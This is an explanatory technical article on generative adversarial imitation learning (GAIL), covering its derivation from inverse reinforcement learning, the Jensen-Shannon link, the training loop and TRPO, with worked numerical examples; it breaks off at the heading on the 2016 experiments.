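# Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL): how it works and where it fails

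## What problem was GAIL meant to solve?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a program to imitate an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from the program's, and at the same time trains the program's decision rule, which is rewarded whenever the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* as a more direct method than first working out what the expert is trying to achieve and then training a program to achieve it.

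Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are two older approaches to the same task. GAIL draws heavily on inverse reinforcement learning but avoids its most computationally demanding step.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. At each small time step, the *state* describes the robot's situation (the angles and speeds of its joints and the height and tilt of its torso), and the *action* is what the robot does next (the torques its motors apply). The simulator computes the next state from the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The next state is usually assumed not to depend on anything earlier once the current state and action are known.

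A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern work it is nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one run, from a starting pose until the robot falls over or a time limit passes. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

A *reward* is a number that comes back after each action. For the robot, it might be the distance gained in that step, minus a small penalty for energy use. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, which can mean giving up some reward now for more later. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, an example from Santana's *An Introduction to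 Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). With γ = 0.99, the sum is 100, so the distant future matters much more. Some papers, including Ho and Ermon's, use *cost* instead, which is reward with the sign reversed.

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that this is usually possible, using highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for one lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, they did not believe they could state the weights with confidence. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.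 People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating instead, which is much easier.

### The task as Ho and Ermon posed it

In imitation learning, a policy called the *learner* is trained to imitate an *expert*, which can be a person or a program. It learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

In Ho and Ermon's version of the task, the learner gets a fixed set of expert demonstrations at the start. It cannot query the expert again, and it receives no reward signal. However, the robot can practise walking in the simulator as often as the training budget allows, and the training program records the resulting states.

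The aim is for the learner to do about as well as the expert, by the expert's own unstated standard. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that the learner is not normally expected to do better. A learner that faithfully copies a clumsy expert has therefore succeeded.

### Copying the expert's actions

*Behavioural cloning* is the obvious first method to try. It splits the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs and trains a network to predict the action from the state, just as one would train a network to label photographs. For continuous actions such as torques, the training typically minimises the squared distance between the network's action and the expert's. For a choice among a few discrete actions, it minimises −log π(a|s), which raises the probability of the expert's action. Cloning needs no simulator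 or reinforcement learning.

The longer a cloned policy runs on its own, the more likely it is to leave the expert's path. If it stays on the path with probability 0.99 at each step, the chance that it is still there after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 steps, the chance is below 1%. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, which ran at ten steps a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving.

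This problem arises because a policy's actions affect its next inputs, whereas a photograph classifier's wrong label has no effect on which photograph comes next. The standard explanation, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is that as soon as the learner makes a mistake, it may meet states quite unlike any in the demonstrations. If the expert walker never stumbles, the recordings contain no state in which the torso tilts badly to one side. The network still outputs torques in that state, but it has not been trained on what to do there, and a bad guess tilts the robot further. The mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is usually called *covariate shift*, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called *compounding error*.

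Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the intuition behind the arithmetic. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the chance that the first error falls at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the pessimistic assumption is that every step from then on is lost. With ε = 0.01, a 10-step episode loses about half a step on average and a 100-step episode loses about 37, so an episode ten times as long loses roughly seventy times as many steps. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the length. Losses in real tasks are often smaller, since a robot that missteps slightly may well recover a familiar stride. More demonstrations also reduce ε. Accordingly, Ho and Ermon's criticism was that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

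If the expert is still available, a fairly direct remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method from Ross and colleagues. It runs the learner's current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data, trains again and repeats. The training data then includes the states the learner reaches by mistake, along with the expert's corrections. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It would be hard to use on the walking robot, because a person would have to say which torques they would have applied halfway through a fall. Ho and Ermon's version of the task also doesn't let the learner ask the expert questions.

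### Inferring the expert's reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) defined it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the extracted reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between *how* an expert solves a task and *why* the expert acts that way.

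An inferred reward is useful for imitation because it also applies to situations the expert never encountered. If the reward favours staying upright and moving forward, a robot that stumbles during practice can learn by trial and error that catching itself earns more reward. Ho and Ermon argue that compounding error is not an issue for IRL because it ranks entire trajectories, whereas cloning fits decisions one time step at a time. IRL had already been used successfully to predict the behaviour of taxi drivers and plan footsteps for four-legged robots.

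IRL has two well-known difficulties, however. The first is that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Under a reward of zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any expert. Some ambiguities are harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, does not change which policy is best. Others can cause problems. Suppose the demonstrations show the robot walking across a flat floor towards a wall. A reward for forward speed fits them, and so does a reward for getting closer to the wall, but the two would lead the robot in opposite directions if it started with the wall behind it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as only partially identifiable from a policy. IRL methods therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward under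 which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Skalse and Abate also point out that any IRL method has to assume some model of how behaviour follows from reward, while the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

The other difficulty is computing time. To check a candidate reward, a classic IRL algorithm has to find a good policy for it, which means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. It then adjusts the reward and repeats the process. If training the walker on one reward takes a day, testing thirty candidates takes a month.

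Ho and Ermon thought much of this effort was misdirected. Researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well the resulting policy imitated the expert. If the policy is what matters, it is not clear why one should pay so heavily for a reward function that does not itself tell the learner how to act. (Someone who wants the reward for its own sake, say to reuse it in a new environment, would answer differently.)

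### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Twelve years before GAIL, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can match an expert without finding the expert's true reward. Their method is called *apprenticeship learning*, though some authors use that term for imitation learning in general. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of the state such as being in the right-hand lane or touching another car. The weights are unknown, but two policies with the same discounted total of every feature earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner only needs to match the expert's totals.

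The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy on those weights. It repeats these two steps until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a negligible lead. The guarantee holds even if the weights found don't resemble the expert's real priorities.

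In Abbeel and Ng's main demonstration, one of them drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. The 15 features covered the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One style was "nice", avoiding collisions above all, and another was "nasty", hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced the general character of all five. In the nasty style, the human was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. Lane use matched less closely. The human split the time almost evenly between the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spent 58% of it in the right lane and 32% in the middle. The test is small but quite persuasive as a test of imitation, and it shows that the method copies the expert's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is worth copying.

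The weak point is the list of features. Ho and Ermon observe that if the expert's true cost can't be built from the chosen features, a learner may do as well as the expert on every cost that can be built from them and still not behave like the expert. For example, a robot could match the expert's average speed and torso height while dragging one foot, if none of the features described its feet. The slow inner loop was easier to fix. Ho and Ermon, with Jayesh Gupta, had removed it in an earlier method that took one small policy step per round instead of fully solving each reinforcement learning problem, but that method still relied on a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

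In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the weight-finding step of Abbeel and Ng's loop as, in effect, training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner's attempts so far. The reinforcement learning step then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. This interpretation also shows how training can fail. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner can't master the trick. The classifier may come to identify the human by star-collecting, and a learner trained on that signal may chase stars and end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

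*Generative adversarial networks* (GANs), a 2014 technique for producing realistic images, use the same kind of contest between two neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into images. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and learns to estimate the probability that each is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator slightly better at telling them apart and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for its images. If even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. Nobody has to list the features that make a photograph look real, because the discriminator learns them from the data.

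GAIL replaces the generator with a policy and images with state-action pairs. A neural network discriminator replaces Abbeel and Ng's weighted features. Unlike an image generator, a policy outputs only actions, and the simulator turns those into states, so training cannot simply pass the discriminator's output back through the policy as a correction. GAIL instead uses that output as a reward and improves the policy by reinforcement learning in small steps, updating the discriminator between them. Ho and Ermon derive this method from inverse reinforcement learning, so it rests on more than an analogy with image generation. For the walking robot, the learner itself produces the stumbles missing from the demonstrations during training. The discriminator can learn to distinguish them from the expert's behavior, and the policy then gets less reward for actions that lead to them.

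## How is GAIL derived from inverse reinforcement learning?

The derivation starts from the slow, two-stage procedure of using IRL to find a cost function, where lower is better, and then using reinforcement learning to find a policy for it. Ho and Ermon found that the resulting policy minimises a formula that doesn't contain the cost function, so a program can minimise the formula directly. GAIL results from one particular choice within that formula.

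### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is a table of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

ρπ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γ^t P(sₜ = s | π)

The sum is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

For example, an environment might have a single state and two actions, "stay", which leads back to the same state, and "leave", which ends the episode. The discount is 0.9 and the policy stays with probability 0.8. Each visit to the state therefore counts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much as the one before, so the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.571. The policy stays on four fifths of these visits and leaves on one fifth, so ρ(stay) = 2.857 and ρ(leave) = 0.714.

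Division recovers the policy: 2.857/(2.857 + 0.714) = 0.8. Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. In a state that the policy never visits, the division is 0/0, but the policy's choice there doesn't affect the occupancy measure. Matching the expert's occupancy measure therefore means matching the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

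Occupancy measures also simplify the mathematics, because a policy's expected total cost is linear in its occupancy measure, though not in the policy's probabilities. This cost is Σ ρπ(s,a) c(s,a), or ρπ·c for short. If staying costs 1 and leaving costs 3, the total is 2.857 + 3 × 0.714 = 5.

Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides between the policy above and one that always leaves. The average of their two occupancy measures is 1.429 for staying and 0.857 for leaving, which belongs to a policy that stays with probability 0.625. Averaging the two policies' probabilities of staying would instead give 0.4. A table of non-negative numbers is a valid occupancy measure if the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. For the policy above, 3.571 = 1 + 0.9 × 2.857. These equations are linear, so any weighted average of two valid tables is also valid.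 This means the set of occupancy measures is *convex*, and the derivation depends on this.

### IRL with an entropy bonus and a penalty

Ho and Ermon start from *maximum causal entropy IRL*, a method due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues. The entropy of a single choice is the average of −log π(a|s), which measures how random the choice is. The *causal entropy* H(π) is the discounted sum of these entropies over the policy's choices. In the example, each choice has an entropy of 0.500, and 3.571 visits give a total of 1.79. A policy that picks either action with equal probability has more entropy per choice (0.693) but leaves sooner, so its total is only 1.26. The bonus therefore favours long episodes as well as varied actions.

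*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the terms "causal" and "entropy". "Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include the randomness of the environment, and maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The entropy bonus models the expert as preferring low costs but acting somewhat randomly, so occasional mistakes do not contradict the model. This is important because human demonstrators make many mistakes.

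The IRL stage chooses the cost function c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of [ρπ·c − H(π)] − ρE·c

where ρE is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ is a penalty on cost functions. The reinforcement learning stage then finds the policy that minimises ρπ·c − H(π) for that c.

Without ψ, the whole expression cannot exceed −H(πE), because the expert's policy is one of the candidates in the inner minimum. It reaches that value only if the expert's policy is the best response to c. A cost of zero everywhere fits any expert in plain IRL, but here it fits only an expert who is as random as possible.

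Many costs still fit the expert's behavior, however. In the example, an expert who stays with probability 0.8 is optimal if the cost is 0.223 for staying and 1.609 for leaving, but also if it is 0 for staying and −0.622 (a small reward) for leaving. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that IRL can also assign almost any rewards to trajectories the expert never takes, provided they come out worse than the expert's. Because Ho and Ermon allow every possible function of state and action as a cost, IRL could easily overfit a small set of demonstrations.

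The penalty ψ deals with this by assigning a number to each cost function, and a value of +∞ rules that function out. The penalty must be convex, meaning the penalty on the average of two cost functions is never more than the average of their penalties.

### How the cost function drops out

The central result is Proposition 3.2 in the first preprint of the paper and Proposition 3.1 in Ho and Ermon's published NeurIPS version. It states that IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields the policy that minimises

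ψ*(ρπ − ρE) − H(π)

Here ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of ψ, defined by ψ*(x) = sup over c of [x·c − ψ(c)], where "sup" means the maximum or, if no c attains one, the least upper bound. With x = ρπ − ρE, the product x·c is the learner's total cost minus the expert's. So ψ* is the largest amount by which the learner's cost can exceed the expert's under any cost function c, after subtracting the penalty ψ(c). The two-stage procedure therefore matches occupancy measures, and ψ determines how it measures the mismatch.

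The proof treats the problem as a game between a policy and a cost function. Define

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + (ρ − ρE)·c

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the policy that belongs to ρ. The argument then has four steps.

1. IRL solves max over c of min over ρ of L. It picks the cost, knowing that the policy will respond as well as it can.
2. The formula in the result is the same game in the opposite order, min over ρ of max over c, because maximising the last two terms over c gives ψ*(ρ − ρE) by definition.
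3. A minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference to the value. IRL's cost function, c̃, and the solution of the formula, ρA, therefore form a *saddle point*, where neither side can do better by changing alone. In particular, ρA minimises L(ρ,c̃).
4. Reinforcement learning on c̃ minimises −H(ρ) + ρ·c̃. That differs from L(ρ,c̃) only by terms that do not involve ρ, so it has the same minimiser. There is only one, so the two routes lead to the same occupancy measure and hence to the same policy.

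Step 3 requires L to be convex in ρ and concave in c, and the set of occupancy measures to be convex, closed and bounded. L is concave in c because ψ is convex. If ψ were not convex, the two orders of play could have different values, and the formula might not describe the policy that IRL leads to. The set of occupancy measures is closed and bounded because the sets of states and actions are finite and the discount is below 1.

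Step 4 needs the entropy term because it makes the optimal policy unique. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitating several interacting agents, also attributes this uniqueness to entropy. Suppose the expert stays with probability 0.8 and there is no entropy bonus. That mixture could be optimal only if staying and leaving were equally good, but then every other mixture would be optimal too, and reinforcement learning might return any of them.

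Finally, the proof relies on IRL having a solution, which the published version states as an assumption. This assumption can fail even for ordinary experts, such as one that always stays. At any finite cost for leaving, a policy with an entropy bonus will still leave occasionally. Raising that cost therefore always improves the fit, so no cost function is best. A penalty that keeps costs bounded restores a solution.

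### Exact matching and linear costs

Each choice of ψ gives a different imitation algorithm. The simplest choice is a constant, which means no penalty. The cost function can then weight any mismatch between the two occupancy measures without limit, so any mismatch makes ψ* infinite and the learner has to match the expert exactly.

In this case, IRL is the *dual* of the matching problem, and the costs are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the requirement ρπ = ρE. Gleave and Toyer derive the same relationship for hand-chosen features, with the reward weights as the multipliers. Classic IRL algorithms adjust the costs step by step. If the expert stays with probability 0.8 and the current learner with probability 0.5, the learner's occupancy measure is 0.909 for each action, while the expert's is 2.857 for staying and 0.714 for leaving. The algorithm lowers the cost of staying in proportion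 to the shortfall of 1.948 and raises the cost of leaving in proportion to the excess of 0.195. It then has to solve the reinforcement learning problem again with the new costs.

A reviewer of Ho and Ermon's submission called the proof of exact matching "quite sloppy" and asked for the standard conditions under which such a dual problem is equivalent to the original. The published version adds one such condition, that the expert's occupancy measure must be positive for every state-action pair. This rules out any expert who always takes the same action in a given state.

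Exact matching is also impractical. The demonstrations are a finite sample, so in a large environment nearly all the entries in the estimated ρE are zero or close to it. The learner would have to avoid good states and actions just because the demonstrations didn't include them. There would also be too many constraints, one for each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon's simulated humanoid has 376 numbers in each observation and 17 in each action. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^393 pairs, or more than 10^118.

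The opposite approach is to allow only a small class of cost functions, by setting ψ to 0 inside the class and +∞ outside it. Then ψ* is the largest cost difference between learner and expert that any function in the class can give. If the class consists of weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the result is an entropy-regularised version of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of feature totals. For example, if the learner exceeds the expert by 3 on one feature and 4 on another, ψ* is 5. A variant by Syed and Schapire uses non-negative weights that add up to 1, so ψ* is the largest excess on any single feature, which is 4 in this example.

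This version scales well because a simple formula gives the worst-case cost function in the class. Ho, Gupta and Ermon's earlier method used it to train large neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions. But this version keeps the weakness of hand-chosen features, since ψ restricts IRL to cost functions in the class, even if none of them explains the expert's behavior well.

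### The penalty that leads to GAIL

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allowed complicated cost functions and still worked with limited data. Their choice, ψGA, allows every cost function that is negative everywhere. Its value is the expert's expected total of g(c(s,a)), where

g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x)

ψGA is +∞ for any cost function that is zero or positive somewhere. The function g has its minimum of 1.39 at x = −0.693. It rises steeply as the cost approaches zero, reaching 4.62 at x = −0.01, and more gently in the other direction, reaching 3.05 at x = −3. The penalty is therefore heavy for a cost function that assigns high (near-zero) costs to the expert's behaviour. Because the penalty is an average over the expert's data, it adapts to the demonstrations, unlike a fixed class of features.

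This odd-looking formula is reverse-engineered so that ψ* becomes the score of a classifier. Substituting ψGA into the definition of the conjugate gives

ψGA*(ρπ − ρE) = sup over c < 0 of Σ [(ρπ − ρE)c + ρE c + ρE log(1 − e^c)]

The two terms in ρE c cancel, which leaves Σ [ρπ c + ρE log(1 − e^c)]. Now write each negative cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. Every negative cost function corresponds to exactly one such D, and the expression becomes

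sup over D of Σ [ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D)]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier to tell two sources of data apart, where D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. It is the negative of the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy. Song and colleagues use the same convention, but Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner. The cost function in IRL is now log(1 − D), so the learner's reward is −log(1 − D), which is high when the classifier gives a high probability that the behaviour came from the expert.

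The classifier's loss function can also vary. Ho and Ermon prove that any strictly decreasing convex loss corresponds to some ψ, and each loss leads to a different measure of mismatch. Later methods have kept the framework and changed the penalty. *IQ-Learn* (2021) gives a general form for ψ that covers many statistical distances, and *RIZE* (2025) describes the same adversarial objective, then turns to a squared penalty on rewards. Song and colleagues extend the derivation to multiple agents, but they assume that the agents' equilibrium is unique.

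### The link to Jensen-Shannon divergence

For a given state-action pair, let p be the fraction of the expert's visits that fall on that pair, and q the same fraction for the learner. The best possible classifier outputs the value of D that maximises p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q).

To turn occupancy measures into shares, they have to add up to 1. One way is to count the time after an episode ends as time spent in an *absorbing state*, which the episode enters and never leaves. Every policy's total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives proper probabilities. For an expert who stays with probability 0.8 and a learner who stays with probability 0.5:

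| | Stay | Leave | After the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.643 |
| Learner's share | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |
| Best D | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Reward, −log(1 − D) | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The learner stays too rarely, and the reward for staying is higher. GAIL applies this correction repeatedly.

With the best D, the classifier's score depends only on how far apart the two distributions are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the identity

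max over D of the score = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p,q)

where JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To calculate it, take the average m = (p + q)/2. The divergence is then ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over draws from p. JS is zero if the distributions are identical and log 2, or 0.693, if they do not overlap at all. In the example, it is 0.032 and the classifier's best score is −1.322. A classifier that always answered ½ would score −log 4, or −1.386, so the best one is only slightly better than guessing.

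Up to constants, then, minimising ψGA* means minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon write the resulting objective as

minimise over π: D_JS(ρπ, ρE) − λH(π)

where λ is zero or more and sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Their D_JS omits the two halves in the usual definition, so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 1.386. They also drop the factor 1 − γ from the formula "for clarity". A reviewer had pointed out that the submission lacked this factor, and the published version accordingly calls the occupancy measure an "unnormalized distribution". None of this affects the best policy if λ is zero. If it isn't, the constants change the balance between imitation and randomness, so a value of λ from one implementation may mean something different in another.

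Ho and Ermon note that this objective, unlike linear apprenticeship learning, can imitate an expert exactly. This is strictly true when λ = 0. When λ is positive, the learner can usually increase entropy with only a very small increase in divergence, so the optimal policy differs slightly from the expert's. They set λ to zero for every experimental task except a simulated reaching arm. A reviewer wondered why entropy had such a large role in the theory when the experiments hardly used it.

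Setting λ = 0 leaves a gap in the argument, because step 4 of the proof used entropy to single out one policy. An exact match is still the only minimum of the divergence, but D is then ½ everywhere and the cost is constant. Reinforcement learning on the final cost alone would therefore not favor the expert's policy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward.

### Where practice departs from the derivation

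The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, but joint angles and torques are continuous. A reviewer said it was unclear whether the theory carried over entirely to continuous spaces, and the published paper still limits its theory to finite spaces.

The loss of convexity is more serious. The game is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost function, but training adjusts the weights of two neural networks, and the game is neither convex nor concave in those weights. The minimax theorem no longer applies, so the derivation does not guarantee that alternating updates will reach the saddle point. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* that gradient methods cannot be expected to find the global optimum of such a problem, so in practice nobody trains the discriminator to convergence between policy updates. The learner is therefore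 following only an approximation to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and how close the approximation is remains unknown.

GAIL, by contrast, works better in practice without the assumption that every negative cost function is available. The demonstrations are a finite list of points, and a learner with continuous actions will almost never reproduce one of them exactly. An unrestricted classifier could therefore memorise the list and label everything else as the learner's. It would make no mistakes, so the measured divergence would be at its maximum however good the imitation was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same problem for GANs, where a moderately sized sample can give accurate averages for simple functions while remaining far from the true distribution by the classical measures of distance.

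A network of limited size avoids this because it can respond only to fairly simple differences. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) analyses GAIL with a *neural network distance*, the largest difference that a given class of networks can detect, and finds that it generalises from samples to the true distributions much better than the Jensen-Shannon divergence does. But limiting the network brings back some of the weakness of linear costs. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the extreme case of a class that contains only constant functions, where the distance is always zero, even for a learner that performs far worse than the expert. A useful discriminator has to be more flexible than that without being able to memorise the demonstrations, and the derivation doesn't specify how flexible to make it.

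## How does the algorithm run, and what did the first experiments show?

GAIL alternates between training two neural networks, the policy and the discriminator. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, each network had two hidden layers of 100 units and started from random weights.

### One iteration

Each iteration has four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record every state-action pair. For Ho and Ermon's walking robots, this produced 50,000 pairs per iteration.
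2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, to increase the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's new pairs.
3. Use the updated discriminator to compute the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)) for each of the learner's pairs.
4. Change the policy slightly so that it collects more of this reward over a whole episode.

The program then discards the learner's pairs and starts again with the new policy.

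Step 2 averages over each set separately, so 200 expert pairs carry as much total weight as 50,000 learner pairs. Santana's version instead pools the two sets and makes several passes over the pool. If the learner's set is much larger, the discriminator will give low values to nearly everything, because almost all the pairs in the pool came from the learner.

As before, D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the reverse convention, so the cost their policy minimises, log D, becomes log(1 − D) here, and the algorithm is the same. Santana notes that most modern implementations also label the expert's data 1 and the learner's 0.

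*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) prints the discriminator's objective in the 2016 convention but the reward, −log(1 − D), in the modern one. Using both formulas as printed would reward the learner for behaving unlike the expert.

### A worked example

Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, A and B. The expert chooses A 80% of the time, and the learner currently chooses each action half the time. A pool of 100 choices from each contains 130 As, 80 of them the expert's, so the best estimate of the probability that an A came from the expert is 80/130, or 0.615. For B, it is 20/70, or 0.286. The formula D = p/(p + q) gives the same values, where p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the learner choose the action. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that this formula is optimal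 for a GAN's discriminator.

The reward is −log(1 − 0.615) = 0.956 for A and −log(1 − 0.286) = 0.336 for B. A earns more because the learner has been choosing it too rarely.

If the program froze these rewards and trained the policy to the end, the learner would always choose A. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert would be 0.075, worse than the 0.051 it started with. GAIL avoids this by changing the policy a little and then updating the discriminator. The table shows how the rewards change if the discriminator is the best possible one at each step.

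| Learner's share of A | D for A | D for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.847 | 0.405 |
| 0.8 (same as expert) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.636 | 1.099 |

The advantage of A shrinks as the learner approaches the expert, and B earns more if the learner overshoots.

In a longer task, the reward also depends on how the learner reached its current state. In *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) write the optimal discriminator's output in terms of two ratios. The first, φ, is the expert's probability of taking action a in state s divided by the learner's. The second, ψ, is the share of time the expert spends in s divided by the learner's share. In the convention used here, the reward is log(1 + φψ).

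Suppose a walking robot leans into a posture that is ten times as common for the learner as for the expert, so ψ = 0.1. Even if it chooses its torques there exactly as the expert would (φ = 1), its reward is only log 1.1, or 0.095, compared with 0.693 for a perfect match on both ratios. To earn more, it has to avoid that posture by acting differently several steps earlier.

### Why the policy step needs reinforcement learning

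An image generator can learn from the discriminator by *backpropagation*, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight affects the final output. This works because every operation between the generator's weights and the discriminator's output is differentiable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both their networks this way.

For a policy, the chain of derivatives breaks in two places. First, the policy network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws a random action from it. The discriminator's derivative with respect to the action stops at this draw. Second, the state comes from the simulator, which GAIL treats as a black box, so no derivative connects the robot's tilt to the torques that caused it. Baram and colleagues point out that GAIL therefore doesn't use the discriminator's derivative with respect to the state.

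Reinforcement learning gets around both breaks by trial and error. It estimates the gradient of the expected total reward as the average, over the recorded pairs, of

∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Following this gradient makes an action more likely if high rewards came after it. The formula needs no derivative of the simulator or the discriminator, only the rewards themselves.

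The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the robot took a good step and then stumbled for unrelated reasons, that step gets a low Q. Ho and Ermon reduced the noise by training another network to predict the total reward from each state. The program can then score an action by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in that state. Even so, the method needs a lot of data for each update.

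Baram and colleagues instead made every step in the chain differentiable. They wrote the random action as the mean plus the spread times a separate random number, so derivatives could pass through the mean and the spread. They also trained a *forward model*, a network that predicts the next state, and passed derivatives through it instead of the simulator. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their method scored 3,670 with four demonstrations, against 3,614 for GAIL. This comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because they took GAIL's score from Ho and Ermon's paper, where each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs, while their own demonstrations had 1,000 steps.

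According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the model-based version of GAIL replaces an approximate gradient on the real environment with an exact gradient on an approximate one. An accurate forward model is often very hard to learn, and errors in the model can bias the gradient so much that training may fail to converge.

### Keeping the policy step small

For step 4, Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a method from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) designed to stop a policy from changing too much at once. The recorded data come from the old policy, but a new policy will visit different states. TRPO first estimates the new policy's return as if it visited the same states as the old one. This estimate matches the true return in value and slope at the old policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves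 the estimate also improves the true return, but this doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

Schulman and colleagues proved that the true return is at least the estimate minus C times the largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Here C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², and ε is the size of the largest advantage. With γ = 0.995, the value Ho and Ermon used, C is about 159,000 times ε, so maximising this bound would barely change the policy at each update. Instead of subtracting this penalty, TRPO maximises the estimate while keeping the average KL divergence over the visited states below a fixed limit. This gives up the strict guarantee, but in Schulman and colleagues' tests the policy still tended to improve steadily with little tuning.

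The cap has an extra benefit in GAIL because the rewards are only valid near the current policy, as the worked example showed. Many newer implementations use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) for this step, which also discourages large policy changes.

### The 2016 experiments

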